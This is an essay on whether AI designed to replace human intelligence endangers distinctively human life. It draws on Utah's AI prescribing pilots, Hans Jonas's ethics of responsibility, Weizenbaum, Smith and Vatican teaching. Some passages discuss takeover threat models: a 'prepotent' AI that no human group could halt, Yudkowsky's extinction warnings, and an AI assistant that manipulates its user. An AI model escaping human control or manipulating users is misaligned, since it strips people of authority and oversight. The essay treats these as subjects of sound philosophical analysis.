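# Would artificial intelligence built to replace human intelligence endanger distinctively human life?

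## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The replacement claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) designed to take over the work of human intelligence endangers distinctively human life. Distinctively human life is life marked by activities that people consider characteristic of human beings, such as reasoning, choosing, caring and answering for one's actions. Some philosophers, computer scientists and religious authorities think the claim is true even if AI kills nobody. Their opponents reply that engineers can design AI to serve human judgement, that people can live well without being needed, or that replacing humanity with artificial successors would be no loss.

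Suppose a doctor starts consulting a diagnostic system on hard cases, as she would a colleague, and sometimes overrules it. The system turns out to be right more often than she is, and after a year or two she follows it every time and signs what it recommends. The hospital then notices that it is paying her only to sign, and stops employing her. Nobody at the hospital intended to end human medical practice, and her patients may be no worse off at any step, while some may be better off.

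Utah has begun to try the last of these steps on a small scale. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began issuing prescriptions there for eight topical acne medicines, in a pilot for which the state waived its law requiring a licensed prescriber, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The patient scans her face and fills in a medical history; the software scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and the next 400 patients' afterwards, in weekly reviews. After that, a physician reviews a sample of at least 10 per cent each month. Each prescription carries the name of a clinician who did not write it. The Utah Department of Commerce allows Legion, which has a similar pilot for renewing prescriptions, to reduce review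 only if physicians agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

AI systems now do much work that until recently needed trained people. For example, Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 published hospital cases, compared with 36.1 per cent for doctors who could consult reference works, according to Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026). But the test used written case descriptions and compared the system only with doctors working alone.

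### Replacing and assisting AI

Replacing AI is meant to do a task without the person who did it, while assisting AI is meant to help that person do it. Researchers who favour assistance often call it augmentation. The overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the term for systems that build on human strengths such as judgement and empathy while making up for human limits of memory and attention. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, write of "intellectual augmentation", which may be as broad as general intelligence or as narrow as clinical judgement. They also question whether AI that improves people's decisions in the near term truly enhances those people, because their own functioning stays as it was. For example, a doctor may decide better while using such a system but be no better than before, or even worse, without it.

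Both definitions depend on what a designer intends a system to do, which may differ from its effect. In one announcement, Nolla described its pilot as one to "complement, not replace, physicians" and also described software that issues first prescriptions independently, as Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor* reported. Both descriptions can be true, because whether software replaces or complements people depends on which task is meant and whose it is. The software replaces a doctor at the task of prescribing for mild acne, but it assists the profession if dermatologists spend the freed hours on melanoma. The company's medical adviser told KSL that he hopes they will, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

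A system designed to assist people can also replace their judgement, as the one in the doctor's consulting room did when she stopped forming a view of her own, even though she kept her job. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) makes the same observation about schools. It argues that any system that stands between people and their thinking can weaken that thinking by substitution or strengthen it by scaffolding, which means prompting the learner and holding back the answer. The paper studied 49 essays by International Baccalaureate students, and 80 per cent of the essays reported that reliance on AI reduces thinking. This is evidence of what the students believe about themselves, but it doesn't measure their thinking.

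Unintended replacement can also happen across a whole society. The campaign site Keep the Future Human warns that unchecked development of autonomous, general-purpose AI will "almost inevitably" end in human replacement, whatever any one company intends. The replacement claim identifies AI by its designer's aim, but the harm its defenders fear comes from the AI's effect. They must therefore either worry about assisting AI as well or confine the claim to AI built to replace, in which case it doesn't cover the doctor who always follows an assisting AI's advice.

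### Judgement, delegation and flourishing

Judgement means reaching a view on what is true or what to do when no agreed rule settles the matter. Grading a patient's acne against a published scale takes little judgement compared with deciding whether an old man with three illnesses should start a drug he can barely afford. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that automated diagnosis cannot decide whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even wanted. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on organisations, sets a similar limit, arguing that machines can substitute for human evaluators where criteria are stable, evidence is accessible and people can measure the errors well enough, as in routine screening or compliance checks.

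The boundary between what people decide by rule and what they decide by judgement moves. When doctors agree on a treatment protocol, they decide by rule what each of them used to decide by judgement. Nolla's software works within protocols that physicians have approved, so some of what looks like a machine displacing judgement is a machine applying a judgement that people made earlier. Whether a machine can itself judge, in the full sense, is a separate dispute, which the definition leaves open.

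Delegation is letting another person or a machine make a decision, or routinely following its advice. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the word for any case in which people give one or more AI systems responsibility for a task they want done. They think people delegate successfully only if they can still understand how the system works and what it will do, convey what they want from it, and keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail. The definition used here also covers the doctor in her second stage, who has delegated even if hospital rules still name her as the one who decides.

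One person can delegate a task to AI and leave another person's judgement unused. Nolla's pilot did not require the consent of any Utah dermatologist. The state had earlier agreed to let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of this agreement only afterwards. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from the programme's list.

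Flourishing is living well as a human being over a whole life, as distinct from feeling pleased at a moment. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele gives the example of teenagers who use chatbots as friends or romantic partners. The chatbot may relieve loneliness for a time, but he expects it to do harm in the longer term because it takes away time and motivation for real company. He and his colleagues at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program assess flourishing in six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial resources. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that, below certain thresholds, a gain in one dimension does not make up for a collapse in another. For example, more entertainment cannot offset coercion.

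Judgement is not among VanderWeele's six domains. He treats reasoning separately, as part of human nature. One could imagine someone doing well in all six domains while machines do most of their reasoning, unless the domains of character and meaning already require people to reason for themselves. People who disagree about the replacement claim often disagree about this case.

### Three readings of "the continuation of distinctively human life"

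On the survival reading, the species must continue. On the activity reading, human beings must also go on doing the things characteristic of them. On the authority reading, people must keep the power to decide their own future, including the power to change course.

Critch and Krueger adopt the survival reading because extinction is fairly concrete and people readily agree that it is important. They therefore say that an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would seem bleak to many people but is "not yet a global threat to human survival". They also leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital emulations of human minds remained.

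Sasha Mudd, who writes a philosophy column for Prospect, is concerned with the activity reading. She imagines a transition to a fully automated world without harm or disruption, and asks whether people should want to live in it. She thinks the gravest danger is a society without the virtues that only human learning can give, and ranks it above rogue AI and lost jobs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre is closer to the authority reading. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) argues for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. According to the Keep the Future Human summary of the essay, he fears that a cheaper and faster alternative to people would end up in control of civilisation.

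A future can satisfy one reading and fail another. Suppose an AI system manages the Earth so well that people live long, study, quarrel and bring up children, but nobody could stop it even if everyone wanted to. The species and most of its characteristic activities survive, though humans have lost their authority. Critch and Krueger call such a system prepotent, meaning that it changes the planet at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans can halt or reverse the change. They think an arbitrary prepotent system would probably be fatal, but grant that with great care people might survive its arrival.

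Suppose people keep an off switch and the legal right to use it, but ask machines what to think on every question and never learn enough to disagree. They still have formal authority, but they hardly reason or choose for themselves. Even this may not be real authority, since someone has to judge when to use the switch.

Critch and Krueger mention in passing a stranger case, in which AI leads humanity to extinction along a path that people could have left at any point. People would then keep their authority until the species died out. In *Beyond Humanity*, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, Gregory Paul and Earl Cox write of a future that ends only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form". If they are right, the activities could continue without any human beings. The philosopher Hans Jonas, by contrast, made it a duty to keep genuine human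 life possible, which requires more than survival and presumably requires human beings to live it.

### The argument as four premises

The argument for the replacement claim is easiest to test on the activity reading:

1. Flourishing depends on people exercising their own judgement.
2. Replacing AI displaces that exercise.
3. What people lose in this way is hard to recover.
4. We ought not to risk such a loss.

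Premises (1) to (3) make up the replacement claim, which is about danger. Premise (4) adds a claim about what to do. Someone could accept that the danger exists and still think the benefits outweigh it.

VanderWeele and Mudd support premise (1) in different ways. VanderWeele holds that a person whose reasoning weakens flourishes less, because reasoning is part of what a human being is. Mudd argues that people who work things out for themselves become able to bear frustration, weigh evidence and examine their own prejudices. Neither argument shows that any particular exercise of judgement matters. A dermatologist who never grades mild acne again still has many other judgements to make. Premise (1) is plausible for judgement as a whole but weak for almost any single task, so a defender also has to show that displacement spreads from one task to others.

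Critch and Krueger give a reason to expect that it will. Once one person can delegate a task to one powerful system, its makers have an incentive to copy and sell it, and their rivals to reproduce it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* gives a reason to expect otherwise. Cheap machine evaluation could reveal exceptions and conflicts that nobody had looked for, and so create more work for human judgement. The paper presents this as a deduction, without evidence that it generally happens, and acknowledges that better automation could reduce the work instead.

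The argument for (3) is that people learn judgement from those who already practise it. Gupta fears that younger doctors, without enough good teaching and real-world exposure, may uncritically accept what AI tells them. A legislature could, within a year, restore a rule that doctors must check every prescription, but training doctors able to do the checking would take longer.

Premise (4) already faces resistance in medicine. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the journal *JAMA* that autonomous AI would probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that they too expect AI to erode doctors' skills, and that they list this among the reasons to prepare for AI working alone. Medical Economics quotes their claim that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, "AI alone surpasses human-AI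 hybrids". *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) points out that tests of this kind isolate reasoning and leave out much of clinical practice. But if the finding holds in the clinic, keeping the doctor's judgement in use would leave patients in worse health, and health is one of VanderWeele's six domains. Patients may also pay more, since HealthDay puts Nolla's app at about $5 a month and a typical visit to a dermatologist at $150 to $300. A defender of (4) has to hold that the loss of judgement is of a kind that such gains cannot offset, and explain where the threshold for such a loss lies.

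The rival views disagree with the argument at different points. Those who favour assistance by design deny that AI must displace judgement. They can accept (2), which concerns only AI built to replace human intelligence, and answer that people are free to build AI that assists it instead. Aguirre accepts the danger and draws the same conclusion, so he wants AI to remain a tool.

Those who think that people don't have to be needed deny (1), or at least the version of it that says judgement has to be exercised in necessary work. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, work supplies income, routine, esteem, community, skill and meaning, but also stress, hierarchy and danger. Automation adds to flourishing if it removes unwanted labour and other arrangements supply those goods better than the job did. The doctor could lose her post and still exercise judgement as a parent,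 a citizen or a chess player, although no patient's life would then depend on her judging correctly.

Succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial beings as the main bearers of intelligence and value. Its supporters can accept (1), (2) and (3) but deny (4). They hold that what is valuable in human life could pass to other beings, so they see no duty to preserve it in human beings.

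## The duty to keep genuine human life possible

Anyone who defends premise (4) has to explain why losing human judgement should matter more than gaining cheaper and better medicine. The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas offered an explanation in his lecture *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He argued that modern technology has given people the power to permanently end or deform human life, and that this power brings a duty to keep genuine human life possible. He published the lecture in 1973 and developed the argument in a book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979.

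### What earlier ethics took for granted

Jonas thought that all earlier ethics assumed, without saying so, that the human condition is fixed, that people can therefore readily tell what is good for human beings, and that human actions, and so human responsibility, do not reach far. He illustrates this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. In it, man ploughs the earth every year and nets the sea without exhausting either. The cities he builds rise and fall, but the people in them stay much the same.

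In such a world, moral rules such as the command to love one's neighbour concerned people who were alive at the same time and could affect one another directly. A person of ordinary intelligence knew enough to act well, as Immanuel Kant maintained, and nobody blamed him for the remote effects of a well-meant act.

Jonas argues that modern technology has made all three assumptions false. Its effects spread across the planet, accumulate and often can't be undone, so each generation acts in conditions for which past experience is a poor guide. People's technical knowledge exceeds their ability to predict its effects. They can also begin to alter human lifespan, behaviour and genes. Earlier moral rules presupposed that there would be human beings to follow them. Because people can now end human existence, Jonas thinks they have a duty not to.

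Jonas's examples in the lecture are ecological damage and biomedicine. He does not discuss AI, but it closely fits his observation that technical success leads people to reward the human abilities that produced it and neglect the others, so that they gain power while their idea of themselves narrows. Someone who has come to think of reasoning as producing correct answers will see no loss when a machine produces more of them. Berdinesen (2023), in an essay that shares the title *The Imperative of Responsibility*, finds an echo of Martin Heidegger in Jonas's distrust of technology. Heidegger thought that modern technology leads people to see both nature and human beings as a stock of material to draw on.

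### How Jonas's imperative differs from Kant's

Under Kant's categorical imperative, a person should act only on a principle that he could will everyone to follow. If everybody made false promises, for example, nobody would believe promises, so a false promise would no longer deceive anyone. Jonas points out that this is a test of logical consistency. The person imagines everyone acting as he does, but he needn't expect that anyone else will.

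Jonas's imperative is to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". The test is what people actually bring about together over an indefinite future. One hospital that replaces its diagnosticians changes little, but if every hospital does so over thirty years, the practice is universal in fact and not only in a thought experiment. Jonas therefore addresses the imperative to public policy rather than to private conduct. A legislature might endanger human medicine in a way that a single doctor who always follows her diagnostic system cannot.

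Jonas concedes that people can also break the imperative without contradicting themselves. A generation could give up having descendants to secure its own happiness, or ruin itself for the sake of its descendants. He claims that human life ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness and immorality outweighs morality. He accepts that no rule of consistency can establish this claim and that only metaphysics can support it.

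### What an impersonal mechanism takes away

Jonas comes closest to the replacement claim when he discusses controlling behaviour with drugs and electrodes. He asks whether schools should drug children to make them willing to learn, and whether anyone should pacify aggressive people by acting on their brains. He does not object to relieving a mental patient's symptoms, but he fears that people will easily move from relieving the patient to relieving society of difficult people. Each time people bypass "the human way of dealing with human problems" with an impersonal mechanism, he argues, they take something from the dignity of the person and move closer to being programmed systems. He thinks this is true even if the person consents and there are no side effects.

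The argument changes when applied to AI, because AI that replaces human intelligence usually doesn't act on anyone's brain. The drug bypasses the pupil whose conduct is at issue, without offering any reason to learn, whereas Nolla's software, when it prescribes for acne, bypasses a dermatologist whose conduct isn't in question. It's hard to say whose dignity suffers, since a patient doesn't wrong a doctor by not consulting her. Acne is also a skin problem, and doctors have long treated such problems by impersonal mechanisms like ointments.

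The argument carries over better to problems between people. In *The Ethics of Responsibility*, Wojewoda (2025) imagines a diagnostic robot that truthfully tells a patient that further treatment is pointless, causing a mental crisis and suicidal thoughts. A good doctor would have considered how to tell him. The same goes for a judge who passes sentence or a manager who dismisses someone. In these cases, people are arguably owed both a correct decision and a human being who faces them and can answer for it.

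Another difference is that an electrode gives no reasons, whereas a language model can explain a lesson to a pupil and answer his objections. The pupil still has to think, so a patient AI tutor may bypass his reasoning less than a teacher who shouts. A system that steers people by choosing what they see, without giving them reasons, is closer to Jonas's electrode. His argument therefore depends more on how AI acts on people than on whether it does somebody's job. It applies more strongly to an AI assistant that manipulates its user than to an AI that replaces a radiologist in reading X-rays.

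Jonas also feared that people would stop being responsible for what they do, and scholars have applied this fear to AI. Ngono (2024) argues that responsibility, as Jonas understood it, cannot pass to AI, so AI's success increases human responsibility. Wojewoda worries that people who use intelligent machines will feel less responsible. He describes organisations in which employees follow technical rules and judge their decisions only by efficiency, as if the decisions had no moral side. If both are right, a hospital that replaces its doctors with AI takes on more responsibility even though fewer people there feel responsible.

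### The heuristics of fear

In the 1979 book Jonas added a rule for choosing between forecasts. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes it as a "pragmatic rule" that gives the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. Jonas justified the rule by an axiom that people must never gamble the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. A heuristic is a way of finding things out, and he called his method a heuristics of fear because people discover what they value when they see it under threat. Unlike someone facing a gun, people have to cultivate this fear, because those who would suffer are strangers who haven't been born.

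Jonas's rule is unusual compared with the ordinary way of weighing risks. Let *p* be the probability that a technology causes a loss *L*, and *B* the benefit if it doesn't. On the ordinary view, people should go ahead if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*. If *p* is one in a thousand, any benefit greater than *L*/999 is enough. On Jonas's rule, if *L* is the loss of humanity's existence or essence, no benefit is enough, however small *p* is, as long as the loss is a real possibility.

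Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks Jonas's theory is quite different from the precautionary principle, although many people credit Jonas with the theory behind it. Under that principle, governments restrict some environmental risks before the science is certain. These restrictions are provisional, and governments balance them against economic costs and adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas thought uncertainty about the distant effects of technology would never go away, and he made restraint an absolute duty.

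Suppose a government is deciding whether to let AI take over all diagnosis in its hospitals and to stop training doctors to do it. Its officials would first work out the worst outcome that is possible given current knowledge. Perhaps in thirty years every hospital uses systems with the same fault, and no living doctor can detect it. They would then ask what frightens them about this. If it is only the extra deaths, a better monitoring system might reassure them. But if they are also horrified that no human would understand a patient's illness, they have discovered that they value something the accuracy figures don't measure.

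Next the officials would ask whether the loss would be total and irreversible. In Utah's acne pilot it would not be, because the state can end the pilot and there are still dermatologists to take over. Even a loss across one country's hospitals may not be, since the country could recruit doctors from abroad. But if the officials decided that the loss would be total and irreversible, and experts disagreed about how likely it was, they would act on the bad forecast even if they thought the good one more probable. They could still look for a way to get the benefit without the risk, such as using the system while training doctors who can diagnose without it.

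Almost no single decision to deploy AI would fail this test. But Jonas's imperative concerns collective action, so a defender can apply the test to a general policy, such as licensing every system that outperforms people at its task, in medicine, teaching, law and government. Jonas warned that dangerous developments mostly look innocent at the start because they are small. However, almost any invention belongs to some series that could end badly. A government that judged pocket calculators by this test as the first step towards the end of human reasoning would have banned them. Applying the test to a series therefore requires evidence that each step makes the next more likely.

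Henriques (2025), in *Entre a Destruição e a Redenção*, applies the heuristics of fear to the danger of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. Henriques defends Yudkowsky's call to halt development. He cites a survey published in 2022 in which the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that people's failure to control future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Henriques wants to restrain new technologies until there is enough data to rule out the bad forecasts, though he admits that this may be utopian. His proposal is milder than Jonas's rule as Guillaume understands it, since new data could end the restraint. The case for restraint is also easier to make for extinction than for replacement,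 because extinction is clearly total and irreversible, while someone who fears the loss of human judgement has to show that it would be both.

### Four objections

Jonas never defines "genuine", and his wordings of the imperative differ in what they require. In one he tells people not to endanger the indefinite continuation of humanity on earth, which fits the survival reading. In another he asks for the future "wholeness of Man", which fits the activity reading better. On the survival reading, the imperative does not rule out an AI that replaces human intelligence but kills nobody. Jonas expected fear to make up for the missing definition, and thought that books such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could help people see what they want to preserve. But people fear different things and get used to many of them. The first test-tube baby horrified many people in 1978, and far fewer feel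 that way today.

A better reply is to define genuine human life by responsibility. Jonas held that only human beings can take responsibility for others, and Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, calls responsibility a defining feature of humanity. On this view, human life remains genuine as long as people can answer for what they do, whether or not they do it well. This fits Jonas's view that humanity should go on even if immorality prevails. It also lets officials check whether enough people would still be able to understand the machines' decisions and answer for them. The definition is narrower than a full account of human nature as a source of norms and leaves out much that people care about, such as friendship. But those who want to improve on human beings have a similar difficulty. De Oliveira (2025), in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human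 Being*, objects that they have no image of the human being to guide the improvement.

Jonas's metaphysics is a more serious weakness. In the book he argues from biology that a living thing has a purpose, which is to go on living, because it must keep taking in matter from outside or die. He takes it as self-evident that having purposes is better than having none, and concludes that the beings who can take responsibility for this good must continue to exist. Guillaume objects that the reasoning is normative from the start, so it risks being circular. He adds that Jonas, who wanted to do without religion, never established that a rational metaphysics was possible. Jonas half admits the problem in an endnote that Dinneen quotes, where he says that his axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views.

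One can answer that every ethics starts from something unproved. Jonas compares his starting point with the belief that it is better for there to be a world than not, a belief that is persuasive though nobody can prove it. People who already think there should be human beings in the future can adopt his imperative without his biology. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), a paper on existential risk, takes the duty to secure a future humanity from Jonas and the tools to reason about it rigorously from the philosopher Derek Parfit. But this answer doesn't work against supporters of succession, who don't share the starting point. They can agree that purposes are good and add that artificial beings may have purposes too. To exclude those beings, Jonas would have to show that only living organisms can have purposes of their own, which his opponents doubt.

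Refusing to build AI that replaces human intelligence can also cause irreversible loss. If that AI would find a cure for a cancer ten years sooner, the patients who die of that cancer in those ten years cannot be brought back. Jonas can reply that however many patients die, humanity can still find the cure, whereas nobody could repair the loss of humanity as a whole. According to an article on Jonas and AI in TheCollector, he held that hopes of a better life cannot justify risking everything.

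Jonas also questions whether longer life is always a gain. If people abolished death, he argues, they would have to abolish birth too, and the world would lose people who see it for the first time. This is no answer to the parents of a child with leukaemia, and Jonas doesn't claim that it is. Under his rule, they would have to accept that the child may die so that humanity runs no risk of losing its existence or its essence. That may be defensible if the danger is extinction, but it's much harder to defend if the danger is that doctors will forget how to diagnose.

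The rule does not settle whether to use AI when refusing it also puts humanity as a whole at risk. Suppose only AI better than any human researcher could stop an engineered pandemic in time. Then refusing the AI carries some probability *q* of the same loss *L*. A rule against staking humanity forbids both choices, so officials would have to compare *p* with *q*, using the kind of forecast Jonas thought too weak to rely on.

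The best reply is that the choice is seldom between AI that replaces human intelligence and no AI, because AI can also assist scientists. If scientists with assistive AI would find the cancer cure eight years sooner, and replacement AI would find it ten years sooner, refusing replacement AI would delay the cure by two years, not ten. The same reasoning applies to the pandemic, unless assistive AI would be too slow to stop it. The strength of this reply depends on how much better replacement AI would be, and nobody yet knows that for the most important cures.

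The remaining objection is political. Jonas thought that representative government served only present interests, because the unborn have no lobby. In the book he considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might be better at imposing restraint, and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside accuses him of ecological authoritarianism. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as part of the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes tyranny so that people will restrain themselves before it becomes necessary. But Jonas's formula, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", did allow for compulsion.

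Stopping AI could take a great deal of compulsion. Henriques reports that Yudkowsky's proposals include shutting down the large computing clusters, tracking every graphics processor sold and bombing data centres that break the ban. It would also be hard to show that a government had acted on a false alarm. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, and *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him against those who dismiss such warnings as one-sided. If the disaster doesn't come, the government can say that its restrictions worked, even if there was never any danger.

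Jonas's defenders have a better reply if genuine human life means life in which people answer for what they do. Rulers who deceive their citizens, or decide everything for them, take away part of what the imperative is meant to protect. Dinneen notes a similar point by the philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari, that responsibility has to come from freedom, so nobody can impose it by a lie. On this reading, the imperative counts against tyranny as well as the most sweeping uses of AI built to replace human intelligence, and its supporters have to persuade voters. Guillaume regards the democratic form of Jonas's ethics as an open question, and it remained open during the 2026 disputes over slowing AI.

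## The view that machines calculate but do not judge

Premise (2) of the argument for the replacement claim is that replacing AI displaces human judgement. How much this matters depends partly on whether the AI can judge. A hospital that replaces its doctors with AI still has something judging each case if the AI can judge, but not if it only calculates. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who acknowledged Jonas among his influences, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers only calculate. He concluded that people ought not to give them certain tasks, including some that computers can do.

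### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13 and later taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he wrote an early chatbot called ELIZA. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words back into questions. The program scanned each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the highest-ranked one. Because "everybody" ranked above "I", a patient who complained about everybody might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. Sarasin (2022) notes that even Weizenbaum spoke of ELIZA in human terms, which undercut his own criticism.

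In the book, Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation, so people can program it. Choosing comes from judgement, in which a person weighs things that have no common measure. For example, a hospital with one bed left could program a computer to give it to the patient with the most expected years of life. The program would decide who gets the bed, but someone would first have to choose, by judgement rather than calculation, to count years of life instead of time spent waiting or the number of small children at home.

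In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) sees no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle reach, and he thinks it wrong to infer from present ignorance what computers can never do. He rejects reading his view as a prediction that computers will fail at hard tasks. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes at length a passage in which he grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions. Some of these may even be correct, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The limits on using computers are therefore ethical, and they can be stated only in terms of what people ought to do.

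A judge who convicts by tossing a coin illustrates Weizenbaum's point. If the defendant is guilty, the verdict is correct, but he can still complain that nothing he did led to the verdict. Weizenbaum said that computers flip coins in a more sophisticated way. That is unfair to a program that examines the evidence. But a program might also convict a guilty man because he resembles people whom courts convicted in the past, and he would have much the same complaint.

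The passage contains two prohibitions. Weizenbaum says that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This prohibition would no longer apply if computers became wise enough. The words "always and necessarily" imply a permanent prohibition, which needs a further argument. Weizenbaum argues that because a computer acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world from a human being's, its intelligence will remain alien to some human affairs however great it becomes. For example, a program that has never been a child or had a parent it could lose might still correctly predict which parent a child will do better with.

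Weizenbaum thought that people, too, sometimes calculate instead of judging. He quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt's complaint that the makers of American policy "did not judge; they calculated". On this view, AI displaces judgement only where people were exercising it. A loan officer who refuses everyone below a certain credit score, for example, calculates as mechanically as software does, so her customers lose no judgement when software replaces her.

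### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Computers are good at what he called reckoning, the skilled manipulation of representations. He argued that judgement also requires a commitment to the world those representations are about. Someone who judges treats her beliefs as answerable to how things are, and she cares whether they are right.

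Suppose a doctor gives penicillin to a patient whose record says he isn't allergic to it, then sees a rash spreading over his chest. She stops trusting the record because she is concerned with the patient, and the record was only a means of treating him. A computer with a camera could also revise the record. But Smith would argue that the camera image is just another representation to the computer, and that it doesn't matter to the computer if the patient dies.

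Smith did not rule out that a machine might one day judge, but he thought that neither deep learning nor any other approach then available would produce one that could. His account suggests that reckoning is likely to go wrong in cases that don't fit the categories a system has learned. But he was at least as worried that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgement, and that they would be so impressed by it that they came to expect nothing more of one another.

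### The Catholic version

The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion from its account of what a person is. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, criticizes AI researchers for defining intelligence by its function, as the ability to produce appropriate responses by whatever means. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, and develops through sensations, emotions and dealings with other people. It therefore calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

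In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), Leo XIV (2026) grants that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing power, but says it only imitates certain functions of intelligence. In his view, it has no body, feels no joy or pain, and does not know from within what love or responsibility is. It also has no conscience and cannot bear responsibility for the consequences of its outputs.

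The encyclical then discusses decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputations. Leo quotes his predecessor Francis, who said that automated systems know nothing of mercy or of "the hope that people are able to change". Leo concedes that a machine can simulate empathy towards the people it excludes, but he thinks political responsibility disappears because nobody answers for excluding them. He also denies that AI is neutral, because every system embodies choices about what to measure and what to ignore. He therefore wants people to be able to identify who must justify each decision, correct it and repair any harm.

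Francis drew much the same distinction as Weizenbaum but reversed his use of "choose" and "decide", saying that machines make technical choices while only human beings decide in their hearts.

An atheist can accept much of the Catholic argument. It takes no faith to believe that AI learns from data rather than by growing up, that its designers build their priorities into it, or that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for doing so. These claims are enough to support Leo's demand for accountability. Faith is necessary to accept the premises that human beings are made in the image of God, that the soul transcends the material world, and that intelligence reaches its highest expression in openness to God.

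The premise that AI has no experiences is harder to classify. Many people without religious beliefs accept it, but there is no agreed test for experience. Leo says that the internal representations and computational processes of AI systems remain unknown, but in the next paragraph he says that these systems do not understand what they produce. If scientists know so little about what happens inside them, his confidence must come from something else, perhaps AI's lack of a living body or a doctrine of the soul.

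The premises that need faith matter most to claims about what AI could become. Without them, the Vatican can still say, as it does at one point, that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. To say that no machine ever could, however it behaved, the Vatican must assume something like an immaterial soul or argue on philosophical grounds that only living bodies can think.

The Vatican also holds that a person's worth comes from being made in God's image and doesn't depend on skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient has full worth. An AI that diagnoses better than every doctor therefore doesn't reduce any doctor's worth. If AI endangers distinctively human life, it must do so by changing how people live and treat one another.

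### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to tell what he thought. He added that Weizenbaum's objection to analysing living things as interacting parts would rule out medicine and experimental biology if taken literally.

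Their most useful disagreement was about psychotherapy by computer, which Weizenbaum opposed even if it "cured" people. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but also does harm. He had noticed that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that patients treated by a computer would learn to see themselves as objects too.

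McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that lobotomy fails as a treatment because it destroys essential parts of patients' personalities. He thought it was too early to build a computer psychotherapist, but he asked what could be immoral about trying if researchers took the usual medical precautions in testing for effectiveness and side effects.

This reply is stronger than it looks because it applies to almost any harm Weizenbaum might name. If sentencing by computer makes prisoners feel like objects, officials should count that among the computer's bad effects. Weizenbaum comes close to agreeing when he says he cannot see how a computer could cure people in a sufficiently broad sense. The two men then disagree about whether computer therapy in fact has the effect Weizenbaum feared. He thought it must, but his only evidence was the comparison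 with surgeons.

However, Weizenbaum also feared that computer therapy would spread an idea of what it means to be human that would be ruinous for human culture. A clinical trial would not detect this, because every patient might get better while people in general gradually came to think of a troubled mind as a faulty mechanism. McCarthy's tests measure harm to patients, but measuring cultural harm would require following a whole society for decades.

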